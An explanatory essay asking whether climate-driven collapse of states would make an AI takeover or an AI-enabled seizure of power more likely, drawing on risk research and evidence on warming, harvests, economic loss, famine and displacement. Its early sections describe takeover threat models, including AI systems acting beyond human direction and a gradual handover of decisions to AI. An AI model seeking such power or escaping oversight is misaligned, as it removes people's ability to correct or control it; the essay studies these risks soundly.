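# Would climate-driven societal collapse make a takeover by advanced AI more likely?

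## What the claim says and what it assumes

Societal collapse is a large, rapid and lasting loss of a society's political order, economic output or population. An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive power over a society, or over the whole world, and people cannot win it back. Scholars mostly study the two separately, but some writers argue that severe climate damage would weaken governments through famine, forced migration and conflict, making them less able to keep control of advanced AI or to stop a small group from seizing power with it.

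"Advanced AI" in this argument means systems that match or exceed skilled humans across most of the work that matters for economic, military and political power. Today's most capable models come from a few companies, known as frontier developers. Training these models takes enormous amounts of compute, which requires chips, data centres and the electricity to run both. A society that is too poor or disordered cannot meet these needs.

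### The five steps

The argument is a chain, and it fails if any one link fails.

1. Climate change does severe damage to harvests, homes, infrastructure and economic output.
2. That damage lowers state capacity, which is a government's ability to raise taxes, administer, enforce its laws and hold the monopoly of force.
3. Advanced AI exists during the same years, and the weakened states are ones that matter for controlling it.
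4. Safeguards get worse. Governments inspect AI developers less often, enforce fewer rules and react more slowly when something goes wrong.
5. Worse safeguards make a catastrophe with AI more likely than it would otherwise have been.

A state can run short of capacity long before it collapses. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives the example of Britain in the Covid-19 pandemic, which consumed much of the country's governmental, medical and scientific resources and, at its peaks, left the health system little room for anything else. The British state did not collapse, but its ministries and hospitals would have had little capacity for a second emergency in the same weeks. A fragile state has so little capacity to begin with that a moderate shock can interrupt its basic functions. The argument therefore does not require collapse. Exhausted officials in Washington or Beijing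 could do more harm to AI safeguards than complete state failure in a country with no AI industry.

The conclusion is a comparison between two worlds. Write C for severe climate damage, A for the existence of advanced AI and T for a takeover. A defender of the claim has to show that

P(T | C) > P(T | not C),

where the bar means "given". No takeover can happen without advanced AI, so each side splits into two factors. For the damaged world, P(T | C) = P(A | C) × P(T | A and C). All the talk of weak governments concerns the second factor. Climate damage may at the same time push the first one down, by ruining the economies that build data centres. Some invented numbers show how much this matters: if the damage cut the chance of advanced AI from 80 to 60 per cent, the chance of a takeover given advanced AI would have to rise by more than a third before the claim came out true.

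The inequality could also hold because climate damage and AI catastrophe share a cause. A world that lets warming continue for decades probably has governments that cooperate badly, and such governments may well regulate AI badly too. Climate damage and AI catastrophe would then tend to occur together even though neither caused the other. The claim is causal, so it requires the damage itself to cause the weakening.

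### Takeover by AI and seizure of power by people

The catastrophe at the end of the chain can take two forms. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot bring them back under it. Its extreme form is takeover, after which no human is in charge. Power concentration means that a person or small group uses AI to gain power that no institution can check. Either could be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship that never ends.

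Bales distinguishes the two and adds a gradual route, which he calls systemic control loss. In this scenario, competing firms and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because those who refuse fall behind. Eventually AI systems make most of the decisions that shape society, even though none of them tried to seize control.

Weak government seems clearly to make takeover more likely. Sceptics doubt that AI systems will seek power hard enough, or be capable enough, to take over, and they expect people to resist. Bales leaves open how good these replies are for society today, but argues that they are weaker for a society facing several crises at once, for two reasons. First, if a few people already hold most of the power, AI systems that work for them start with much of it and need to gain less. Second, a society that has lost its capacity to deal with problems is less likely to notice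 the danger, agree that it must act, find a workable plan and carry it out together. Only the second reason applies directly to climate damage, because a drought, for example, does not by itself give an AI system access to anything.

The effect on power concentration could go either way. A government too weak to break up monopolies or arrest coup plotters makes monopolies and coups more likely. But a strong state, with its police, tax registers and army, is also the most useful thing a would-be autocrat can capture, and if AI runs the surveillance and weapons, he needs fewer people to obey him. Bales says in a footnote that AI could lower state capacity in some states and raise it in others, or could lower it first and so enable authoritarian coups that raise it again. He also mentions a view that, during the Spanish conquests in the Americas, the concentrated power of the south was easier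 to seize than the diffuse power of the north. If that view is right, a collapse that scatters power among provinces and militias leaves a small group with less to capture.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood et al., 2023), a briefing note published by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and other assets where the hazard strikes. Vulnerability is the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make them more susceptible to harm. In a flood, the hazard is the rising river, exposure is the number of houses on the floodplain, and vulnerability is their thin walls and the lack of a warning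 system.

In the climate argument, the hazard is an AI system that escapes control, or a group that intends to use one. Exposure is the extent to which people, power grids and armies depend on AI or are within its reach. The five steps concern only vulnerability, which is the condition of the states that should contain the hazard. A storm can therefore appear twice in the argument, first as the hazard that damages a state and then as the reason that state is vulnerable to something else. The claim that struggling governments would rush to deploy AI to cope with shortages is a different argument, about hazard and exposure, and needs different evidence.

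The claim treats climate damage as a risk factor for an AI catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, take this concept from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor is a situation or event that may not itself be an existential risk but raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or reduces our ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push the countries in it towards weapons of mass destruction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat present-day AI as the risk factor instead, because they think it could make other catastrophes more likely.

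Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, would ask what climate change contributes, in a particular scenario, to an overall level of risk that has many other drivers. They think it misguided to ask whether climate change "is" an existential risk. On their account, 3°C of warming could be entirely manageable in a world with adaptive technology, a great deal of cooperation, and trust in institutions, but catastrophic in a world of conflict and polarisation where factories mass-produce lethal autonomous weapons. The weapons bring their example close to the subject of AI. The example is also a reason not to measure the danger by temperature alone, since a warmer world with sound governments could well be safer from AI than a cooler one with bad governments.

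### How much of the world has to collapse

Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022) complain in *Climate change and the threat to civilization* that discussion of how climate change might bring down present-day civilisation has come mostly from journalists, philosophers, novelists and filmmakers. They define a collapsed society as one that can no longer carry out the basic functions of government, which are to keep people safe, uphold the law and ensure that people have food and water. This is very close to a loss of state capacity, so their scheme is convenient here. They describe three scenarios of increasing severity, which they say are not predictions.

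In a local collapse, vulnerable places fail while civilisation elsewhere largely adapts. Steel and his co-authors give the Syrian civil war as an example. Model simulations indicate that climate change made the kind of drought implicated in the war more than twice as likely, though they add that other causes, such as existing political conflict and incompetent government, may be crucial in such cases. Syria trains no frontier models, and Bales notes that most advanced models come from a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China. A collapse on the Syrian scale therefore leaves in place the governments that could oversee frontier developers, and can affect them only indirectly. Steel and his co-authors describe one such effect, the rise of right-wing populism in Europe in response to the arrival of Syrian refugees. Their paper is not about AI and gives no evidence that this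 effect would lead to weaker AI safeguards.

Their "broken world", a term borrowed from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, is much worse. Cities and sometimes whole nations collapse in many regions, but some large cities and national governments survive, functioning badly and short of food and water. The AI argument is strongest here, because a surviving city might still have data centres and engineers, and a government too busy with rationing and border defence to watch what they do. But this works only if there is enough wealth and order to keep chip factories and power stations running, and too little to keep a competent regulator.

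In a global collapse, people have virtually abandoned every large urban area, no functioning nation state remains and the world's population has fallen significantly. The argument then mostly fails, because nobody is left to build advanced AI or to enforce safeguards on it. The exception is a takeover that had already begun before the last states collapsed. This exception matters because Steel and colleagues picture global collapse as an extension of the broken world, a process that starts small and may take a century or more, so a declining civilisation could spend decades in the broken condition. Whether advanced AI would exist by then depends on timing, and the forum post *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* puts forecasts for AGI and the tipping points on one timeline.

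### Accounts of risks that compound

Steel and colleagues also describe three mechanisms that could lead to a broken world or a global collapse. First, heat, drought and floods may directly undermine farming and water supply. Second, shortages may cause political conflict and bad decisions, such as bans on food exports, which make adaptation harder and spread the harm. The third mechanism, exogenous shock vulnerability, is closest to the AI claim. Climate change weakens a society's ability to adapt, and some other kind of shock then brings it down. The shocks they name are wars and pandemics. An AI catastrophe would be another such shock, but in their account the shock causes the collapse, whereas in the AI argument a partial collapse comes first and lets the takeover succeed.

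Work on AI alone describes a similar pattern. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that the danger comes from abrupt, large-scale events, set off by superintelligent AI, that end in human extinction or irreversible decline. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions slowly weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and manipulation and surveillance have eroded public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents then sets off blackouts, market crashes, riots and finally wars.

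The climate claim combines the two hypotheses. Society erodes slowly, as in the accumulative hypothesis, but climate change causes the erosion, and the sudden takeover described by the decisive hypothesis may follow. Kasirzadeh mentions climate change only as an analogy, in which each emission looks minor but the sum does not. She also answers an objection that applies equally to the climate version, that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, as the spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. This reply is only half convincing, because Covid-19 showed that shocks travel fast but not that societies fail to recover from them. Stauffer and colleagues put its death toll at 6 to 20 million people, around 0.1 per cent of the world's population.

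Bales goes further into how harms reinforce one another. His "polycrisis" model has three parts. AI causes several distinct harms, among them cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth; the harms interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of each alone; and the total is large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. He claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study. Most of the interaction runs through society's capacity to respond, which he thinks AI could damage in four ways:

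- Unemployment and inequality breed unrest and coup attempts.
- Constant emergencies exhaust institutions and induce "disaster fatigue".
- Rich people buy protection from the harms and lose interest in fixing them.
- Disinformation makes it hard to agree on what the problem is.

The point about exhaustion applies equally to climate damage. The point about the insulation of the rich also applies to a fair degree, since they can pay for cooling and move away from floods. Disinformation is much less connected to climate damage. A larger difference is that in Bales's model AI itself weakens society, so it is necessarily present when society is weak, whereas anyone making the climate argument has to show that AI and a weakened society would coincide. Bales also assumes that AI changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. The climate argument needs a similar assumption, because if everything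 happened within days, even a healthy government might react too late, and its capacity would make little difference.

Stauffer and colleagues cover both climate change and AI in one briefing note. From a catalogue of 302 hazards, they picked ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe, relying on a literature review, consultations and 254 responses to a survey of experts. The catalogue included neither climate change nor AI, but the note adds them as the most transformative processes, able to create, modify or amplify other hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. It says that climate change makes systems costlier to maintain and "reduces the ability to address unrelated risks". If AI is counted among those unrelated risks, this sentence contains most of the proposed chain from climate change to AI takeover. However, the support for it is expert judgement, and is sometimes thin. For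 example, the unanimous verdict that international armed conflict can escalate rests on 26 answers. The passage on climate change goes on to cover food systems, infrastructure, pandemics and volcanic eruptions, but AI is covered in a separate passage.

More recent work on compounding risk has covered other combinations of risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) grew out of meetings on AI and biosecurity, cyber operations, nuclear risk and military integration, but none on climate. *Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis*, a preprint on 14 self-reinforcing dynamics, does cover environmental crisis, and concludes that AI both strengthens the interlocking crises and may counteract them.

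Few authors defend the exact claim. Richard Ren comes close in a forum post, *Should longtermists focus more on climate resilience*, which treats climate damage as a multiplier of existential risks, though he grants that he had little quantitative evidence. Most of the claim's support comes from separate research on why states collapse, how governments oversee AI, and how rulers use emergencies. None of those researchers set out to test the whole causal chain, and a finding about one link may not apply to the next. For instance, evidence that drought can help start a civil war in a poor farming country is weak evidence about regulators in a rich one.

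Even the link between climate change and societal collapse, which has the longest record, is uncertain. The collapses that historians and archaeologists have studied were local, so Steel and colleagues call any account of how such failures might spread across the world "inevitably somewhat speculative". Climate alone rarely caused these collapses; more often, several stresses combined. Steel and colleagues take this as a warning, because it means a society could collapse from climate impacts it might have adapted to. They also ask researchers to study the societies that did adapt. For example, cities on sinking ground have often built major sea defences and stayed where they were.

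## Whether food shortage and economic loss could bring states down

### How much warming to expect

Every year the United Nations Environment Programme compares countries' emissions with the goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement. Its 2026 report found that current policies could bring 2.8°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100, with further warming afterwards, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Warming would be 2.6°C if countries fully carried out their latest pledges and kept up similar efforts afterwards, and about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) separately projects 2.7°C under current policies, with a range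 of 2.2 to 3.4°C.

These projections were higher, at 3 to 3.5°C, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). Most of the fall happened some years ago. UNEP's current-policy figure was already 2.8°C in 2025, and Climate Action Tracker finds that governments' combined efforts have stalled for five years in a row. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions are still rising, but more slowly, by an average of 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, compared with 1.7 per cent between 1990 and 2015.

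For collapse, the worst cases matter more than the central projection. The Polish site GeekWeek, in *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), gives a 10 per cent risk of warming above 3.4°C. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from a news summary of UNEP's report. In earlier editions, UNEP usually quoted the level that warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below. If the 2026 figures do the same, and if the 10 per cent is right, the chance of passing 3°C by 2100 is between a tenth and a third.

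In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord argued that extreme warming had become less likely than it looked when he wrote his book on existential risk about five years earlier. One of his two reasons concerns emissions. Climate scientists had long used four standard pathways, and many of the direst forecasts rested on the highest, RCP 8.5. Ord thinks it is now clear that the world is not on that pathway and is heading somewhere between the lowest two. This may be slightly optimistic, because 2.8°C is about what the upper of those two would bring, but RCP 8.5 would bring much more warming than either.

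His other reason is that scientists have narrowed their estimates of climate sensitivity, which is roughly the warming that would follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Without feedbacks, a doubling would add about 1.2°C. Water vapour and clouds amplify this by an uncertain amount, and for forty years scientists could say only that the total was probably between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, has since narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C and considers it 95 per cent likely that the true value is below 5°C. Ord points out that climate policy reduced the danger by lowering emissions, while the new estimate showed that the danger had been smaller all along.

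Ord's argument covers how much carbon people will emit and how much warming that carbon will cause. He gives no comparable update on how much damage a given amount of warming does, which matters most for the survival of states.

### What "Climate Endgame" claims

People who think climate change could end civilisation often cite *Climate Endgame* by Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), who are more worried than Ord about how high temperatures could go. They put the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C at 18 per cent, and attribute the figure to the same IPCC assessment. That looks too high given the range they quote from the assessment. If two thirds of the probability lies between 2.5 and 4°C and the rest splits evenly, only about a sixth lies above 4°C, and less than that above 4.5°C. Ord is more convincing on this point. Kemp and his colleagues make a stronger case when they say that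 models often leave out feedbacks such as thawing permafrost and drought in the Amazon. They also mention simulations in which certain low clouds break up and add about 8°C of warming, although they call such effects largely speculative.

Their main claim is that researchers have neglected the worst cases. Few studies estimate the total effects of warming of 3°C or more, and fewer still follow the damage from one system into another. The authors see four reasons for concern:

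- Climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies.
- It could directly set off other disasters, such as wars between states or epidemics.
- It could put so many indirect stresses on societies at once that systems fail together across borders, as banks did in 2008.
- It could leave humanity unable to recover from some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

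The last of these is the closest to the argument about AI. Kemp and his co-authors call it latent risk, meaning a danger that is dormant under one set of conditions and becomes active under another.

The paper gives no probability that any of this will happen. It lists how famine, conflict or financial crisis might bring down a modern society as one of four questions for future research, so it can't be cited as proof that climate change will cause collapse. It also warns against drawing quick lessons from premodern societies, since modern trade and transport can cushion a local disaster, although they can also spread one.

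The paper's most striking evidence is a map of where the average annual temperature would exceed 29°C in about 2070. Today only 0.8 per cent of the Earth's land is that hot, mostly in the Sahara. Around 2 billion people could live in such places by then, compared with 30 million now, and the hot areas overlap closely with the states that already rank as most fragile. But the scenario behind the map reaches 2.8°C of warming in about 2070, three decades before current policies would, and assumes rapid population growth. The map also pairs future heat with present fragility, which the paper acknowledges is a rough proxy. It marks the capitals of nuclear powers and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, but not data centres. The United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are, lie almost wholly outside the hot areas.

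### From a failed harvest to an unpaid army

State failure caused by food shortage would start with bad weather in several major farming regions in the same year. A handful of countries supply most of the grain on the world market, so importers could not easily find other suppliers.

A poor harvest raises grain prices by a much larger percentage than the shortfall, because people will give up almost anything else before they give up bread and rice. If a 10 per cent price rise makes people buy only 1 per cent less grain, a harvest 3 per cent short, with no stocks to draw on, would push the price up by about 30 per cent. This is a nuisance in rich countries, but in poor ones, where many families spend half their income on food, it means people skip meals.

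Governments make food price rises worse when they ban exports. A ban keeps food cheap at home but takes grain off the world market, which raises the world price further and tempts other exporters to do the same. In 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and others restricted rice exports, and the world price roughly tripled within months. There had been no great failure of the rice harvest, so fear of shortage caused much of the rise. Martin and Anderson (2012), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation during Commodity Price Booms*, estimated that measures of this kind accounted for 45 per cent of the rise in rice prices between 2005 and 2008, and almost 30 per cent of the rise in wheat prices.

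The shock then strains an importing country's budget by raising spending and reducing revenue. Grain, usually priced in dollars, costs more, so the government has to spend more on subsidies if it wants to keep bread affordable. Meanwhile it collects less tax, since its own farmers may have lost their crops and families who spend everything on food buy little else. If the government can borrow, it gets through the year, but otherwise it will print money or stop paying people. Officials whose wages no longer feed a family take bribes, find second jobs or stay at home, and soldiers may do worse, such as staging a coup. By this stage the state has lost the kind of capacity that the AI argument is concerned with.

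Each step has happened somewhere, but it is much harder to find a case where the whole sequence ended in the collapse of a state that had worked reasonably well. Food riots in Haiti in April 2008 led to the prime minister's dismissal, but the country's institutions had been weak for decades. Sri Lanka in 2022 is a closer example. A sudden ban on chemical fertiliser in 2021 had cut the rice harvest, the pandemic had kept tourists away, and earlier tax cuts had reduced government revenue. The country ran out of foreign currency and defaulted on its debts, and food prices nearly doubled in a year. In July, crowds stormed the president's residence and he fled abroad. Parliament chose a successor within days, and voters elected another president in 2024. The crisis brought down the government, but the state survived. It was caused mostly by bad policy, and the climate contributed little.

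Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021), in *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, tried to map the evidence for the whole route from climate change to societal collapse. They drew a causal loop diagram, which uses arrows to show how factors influence one another, with thicker arrows for links that have more studies. The arrows run from climate change through damaged farming and disrupted food supply to economic shocks, political instability, starvation, migration and conflict. They can also form loops. For example, crop failure can cause conflict, and conflict keeps farmers from their fields. Because modern societies have seldom collapsed, the researchers looked for studies of things that contribute to collapse, which Kemp and colleagues list as mortality, conflict and emigration. Kemp and colleagues count 41 studies behind the map and recommend more work of this sort.

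The diagram is a good guide to what researchers have studied, but a thick line means only that many people have examined a link, not that the effect is strong. The studies behind neighbouring arrows may also cover different countries or decades. Even if every link is plausible, the whole chain may be implausible. If each of five links holds half the time, the whole chain holds about 3 per cent of the time. The stand-ins for collapse are also much milder than collapse. Many countries have had high mortality, conflict and emigration at once and kept a working government.

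### Average harvests and bad years

Most projections show food becoming less scarce, even with warming. If it became steadily scarcer instead, more and more countries would enter this sequence. *A meta-analysis of projected global food demand* (van Dijk, Morley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 studies that together cover a wide range of economic futures. It found that, without climate change, total food demand would grow by 35 to 56 per cent from 2010 to 2050, in most scenarios faster than population, so the average person would eat more. The change in the number of people at risk of hunger would range from a fall of 91 per cent to a rise of 8 per cent. Including climate change widened the ranges somewhat, to a rise of 30 to 62 per cent for demand and from a fall of 91 per cent to a rise of 30 per cent for hunger, but the differences were not statistically significant.

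Hunger in 2050 depends far more on whether poor countries grow richer than on how much the climate warms by then. But the studies stop in 2050, and the world will be warmer by the end of the century. "Demand" in these models means what people buy at the price the model calculates, so it largely leaves out the needs of people who cannot pay. The upper end of the range, with 30 per cent more people at risk of hunger, describes a poor and divided world, where governments would probably be weakest.

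More recent work on crop yields finds larger losses than many economists had expected, and in unexpected places. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren, Carleton and colleagues, 2025) uses records of six staple crops from more than 12,000 regions in 54 countries. It examines how farmers in hot and cool, rich and poor places already cope with heat, and allows for similar adjustments in future. Even with these adjustments, each degree of warming would reduce the world's crop production by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4 per cent of recommended consumption. Warming from today's 1.4°C to 2.8°C would therefore mean a loss of roughly 6 per cent of recommended consumption. This is a serious loss, but one or two decades of ordinary improvement in yields could make up for it.

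Much of the loss in their results comes from the most productive farmland, including the American Midwest, where the climate is now favourable and farmers have had little reason to adapt. This partly answers the objection that climate damage would fall only on countries with no AI industry. Yet the United States grows far more grain than its people need for food. It exports grain on a large scale and turns more than a third of its maize into ethanol for cars, so a poor harvest would reduce supplies of ethanol and cheap beef long before it caused a shortage of bread. China imports much of its soya but holds around half of the world's stored wheat and an even larger share of its stored maize. In both countries, a failed harvest could anger voters or worry officials without bringing the state anywhere near collapse.

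The usual objection to the reassuring projections is that they describe averages, which can obscure the particular years in which people starve. A model that assumes uninterrupted trade and little change from year to year cannot produce a year like 2008. If several exporters lose their crops at the same time, governments may panic even if the world grows plenty of food over the decade.

The chance of such a year depends heavily on the temperature. The best-known estimate, which Kemp and colleagues cite, comes from *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* (Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues, 2018). It covers the four biggest maize exporters, which supply 87 per cent of the maize traded between countries. (Kemp and colleagues mistakenly give this as 87 per cent of production.) The chance that all four lose more than a tenth of their crop in the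 same year is close to zero in today's climate, but it rises to 7 per cent a year at 2°C of warming and 86 per cent at 4°C. If the years are independent, a 7 per cent annual chance makes at least one such failure about 77 per cent likely over twenty years.

The 86 per cent figure compares future harvests with present ones and assumes that farmers go on growing the same varieties in the same places. At 4°C, most of it therefore reflects a permanent fall in the average yield, to which markets and farmers would have had decades to adjust, rather than a surprise shortage nearly every year. The 7 per cent figure describes sudden shocks better, and 2012 offers a recent example of one. Drought cut the American maize harvest that year by about an eighth from the year before and sent the price to a record, but no government clearly fell because of it.

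However, current models may miss some of the danger. In *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated in climate and crop model projections*, Kornhuber, Lesk and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the jet stream, the band of fast wind that steers weather around the northern hemisphere, bends into large, slow waves. These waves can bring heat or drought to several farming regions at the same time. The researchers found that climate models reproduce the waves fairly well but underestimate the extreme weather on the ground and the resulting crop losses. Nobody yet has a reliable probability for a joint failure of wheat, maize, soya and rice at 2.8°C, the figure most needed to assess the food argument.

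The food shock of 2022 offers a rough test of whether a climate-driven one could bring states down, although it did not start with the weather. That March, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the UN's index of food prices reached its highest level since records began in 1990. Hunger increased, and several governments, including Sri Lanka's, were in serious trouble, but it is hard to name a functioning state that collapsed as a result. In richer countries, voters angry about prices turned against governing parties, which lost ground in many elections in 2024. New ministers may care more or less about AI than their predecessors did, but the regulators and courts remained in place. A climate shock could be larger, or could return before countries had rebuilt their stocks and paid off their debts, and the experience of 2022 does not show that states would survive that.

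### What warming would cost the economy

Climate change damages economies as well as food supplies. Heat slows outdoor work, storms wreck buildings and roads, and rising seas force cities to pay for sea walls. If this damage made countries poor enough, their governments would lose tax revenue even if harvests held up.

Estimates of the total economic loss vary widely. *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (Nordhaus, 2017) puts it at 2.1 per cent of world income for 3°C of warming. *Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature* (Waidelich, Batibeniz and colleagues, 2024), which adds the effects of variable temperatures and extreme rain, estimates a loss of about 10 per cent at 3°C, and up to 17 per cent in poor countries at low latitudes. The first version of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) concludes that 1°C of warming cuts world output by 12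 per cent.

Much of the gap between estimates of economic loss comes from method. Economists cannot observe a world at 3°C, so most compare a country's output in warmer and cooler years and extend the pattern to higher temperatures. Bilal and Känzig instead used changes in global temperature, which are more closely tied to storms, heatwaves and other extremes than changes in a single country's temperature are. Economists also disagree about whether a hot year lowers output temporarily or slows growth permanently. This matters because a small difference in growth compounds into a large difference in income over several decades.

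The most widely reported recent estimate of economic loss from climate change no longer stands. *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) used data from more than 1,600 regions and concluded that past emissions had already committed the world to a 19 per cent loss of income by mid-century (likely range 11 to 29 per cent), compared with a world without further climate change. Central banks adopted the method in the scenarios they use to test the financial system. *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* (Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang, 2025) then found that the results depended heavily on data from Uzbekistan, whose output figures for the late 1990s contained errors. Leaving Uzbekistan out reduced the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62 to 23 per cent. Another criticism was that neighbouring regions share the same weather,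 so the data contained less independent information than the original analysis assumed.

*Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. The researchers had corrected the Uzbek data and widened their margins of error, and they agreed that the changes were too large for an ordinary correction. Their revised estimate, which they planned to submit for new peer review, is a loss of 17 per cent by mid-century, with a range from 6 to 31 per cent, or from a bad recession to something like the Great Depression. The central figure has hardly moved, which its defenders find reassuring, but a global estimate that shifts so much with five years of data from one medium-sized economy was less reliable than its precision suggested.

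Even the high estimates compare a future with climate damage to one without it, and incomes usually grow in both, so they do not imply a world poorer than today's. If income per person would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, it would be about 4.4 times today's level after 75 years. A 20 per cent loss would leave it at 3.5 times, and a 50 per cent loss at 2.2 times. Spread evenly over the period, the 20 per cent loss amounts to about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. It is hard to see how that alone would bring down a government, since tax revenue would still be several times what it is now.

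This calculation assumes that growth continues and losses arrive gradually, but neither is guaranteed in the places most at risk. The world average for 2100 is no help to a country that loses a third of its output in one hurricane season and has debts in foreign currency. The estimates also tell us little about the kind of event that worries Kemp and colleagues, who observe that economists have written a great deal about median damage and far less about the chance that climate change sets off a global financial crisis. Most of the estimates are based on the effects of past weather, so they cannot include a breakdown that has not yet happened.

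A fall in output does not necessarily weaken a state to the same degree. American output shrank by more than a quarter in the Great Depression, but the federal government came out of it larger and with new powers to regulate banks and industry. Venezuela's economy shrank by roughly three quarters between 2013 and 2021. Medical care, electricity and other public services decayed, and millions of people left, but the government kept control of the army, continued to jail opponents and stayed in office throughout. A government that survives in this way may still be unable to enforce AI safeguards, because inspecting a developer takes skilled civil servants, who tend to be among the first to leave.

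### Whether famine destroys states or follows from their failure

Countries with famines tend to have weak governments, but in recent cases the weakness usually came before the famine, so this pattern doesn't show that hunger destroys states. UN agencies and charities use a common definition of famine, under which at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, about a third of children are acutely malnourished, and hunger and disease kill at least two people in every 10,000 each day. Experts using this definition confirmed famine in parts of Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017, Sudan in 2024 and Gaza in 2025, all of which were at war at the time.

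The Somali famine killed about 258,000 people, half of them children under five. It followed one of the worst droughts in decades, but it isn't a clear example of climate destroying a society, because Somalia's central government had already fallen in 1991. By 2011 the armed group al-Shabaab held much of the south, where it had expelled many aid agencies, and American anti-terrorism rules made other donors nervous about sending food there. The same drought struck parts of Kenya and Ethiopia. Millions of people went hungry in both countries, but neither had a famine, largely because the two governments could distribute food and let others do so.

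A still longer drought began in late 2020, when the first of five consecutive rainy seasons failed. World Weather Attribution, a group of scientists who estimate how far climate change contributes to extreme weather, concluded that warming had made the drought at least 100 times more likely. That makes it a better test of climate change's effects than the 2011 drought. Experts repeatedly warned of famine in Somalia in 2022 but never declared one, partly because donors sent more aid and sent it sooner than in 2011. An estimated 43,000 people still died. The Somali state was weak, but it did not collapse. In the second half of 2022 it retook territory from al-Shabaab with the help of clan militias, some of which had turned against the group because it kept taxing them during the drought.

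Southern Madagascar is an example of severe drought without a war. In 2021 the UN's food agency described the hunger there as the first famine-like conditions driven by climate change, but World Weather Attribution found that warming had contributed little, if anything, and pointed instead to poverty and dependence on rain. The government survived the drought, but soldiers overthrew it in 2025 after weeks of protest that began over water and power cuts in the capital. Failing services thus led to the government's fall, though not through crop failure and famine.

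Strong states have survived far worse. Tens of millions of Chinese people starved between 1959 and 1961, and the Communist Party stayed in power. In North Korea in the 1990s, famine killed at least several hundred thousand people, and the ruling family kept control partly by deciding who got food. These governments caused or greatly worsened the hunger themselves, and were ruthless enough to stay in power through it. A more humane government might have found it harder to survive, but it would probably have imported food sooner.

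Hunger may still weaken some states. War can destroy a country's harvests, and hunger can then drive people to join militias. Ethiopia is the clearest case of famine helping to bring down a ruler. In 1973, Haile Selassie's government concealed a famine in the northern province of Wollo. The scandal helped discredit him while fuel prices were rising and strikes and army mutinies over pay and bad food were spreading through the country. Officers deposed him in September 1974. They nationalised all farmland and built a much larger army and a more intrusive government than he had ever had. Within ten years, while they were fighting rebels in the north, Ethiopia had a far deadlier famine.

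## Whether displacement and conflict could bring states down

Climate damage could also weaken states, because it drives people from their homes and somewhat increases violence. The extra violence occurs mostly in countries that were already weak. There is little evidence that displacement causes it, although popular accounts usually say that drought pushes people into cities or across borders, where competition for jobs, land and water turns violent.

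### Who moves, and how far

Most people who flee a disaster stay in their own country, and many soon go home. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC), which compiles figures from governments, aid agencies and the press, counts both the movements during a year and the people still away from home on 31 December, whenever they left. A person who flees three floods in a year adds three to the first count. According to IDMC's *Global Report on Internal Displacement* (2026), disasters caused 29.9 million movements in 2025, but 13.6 million people were still away from home because of disasters at the end of the year.

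The number of movements in a year depends heavily on a few storms and floods, so one year is a poor guide to the trend. In 2024 the number was 45.8 million. About 2.5 million of the movements in 2025 followed earthquakes, tsunami alerts and other events unrelated to the climate. Drought accounts for only 529,000, which is probably too low, because families leave a drying farm gradually and nobody records the date.

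A high displacement figure can even be a sign of a capable government. After a huge earthquake off Russia's far east, tsunami alerts led nearly 1.6 million people in Chile and Japan to leave the coast, and no large-scale destruction followed. The Philippines had more than a third of the world's disaster movements in 2025, but these do not put its government in danger of collapse.

Conflict keeps people away from home for longer than disasters do. At the end of 2025, 68.6 million people remained displaced by conflict and violence, five times as many as by disasters. This figure is also uncertain, because nearly three quarters of the countries concerned had no up-to-date count.

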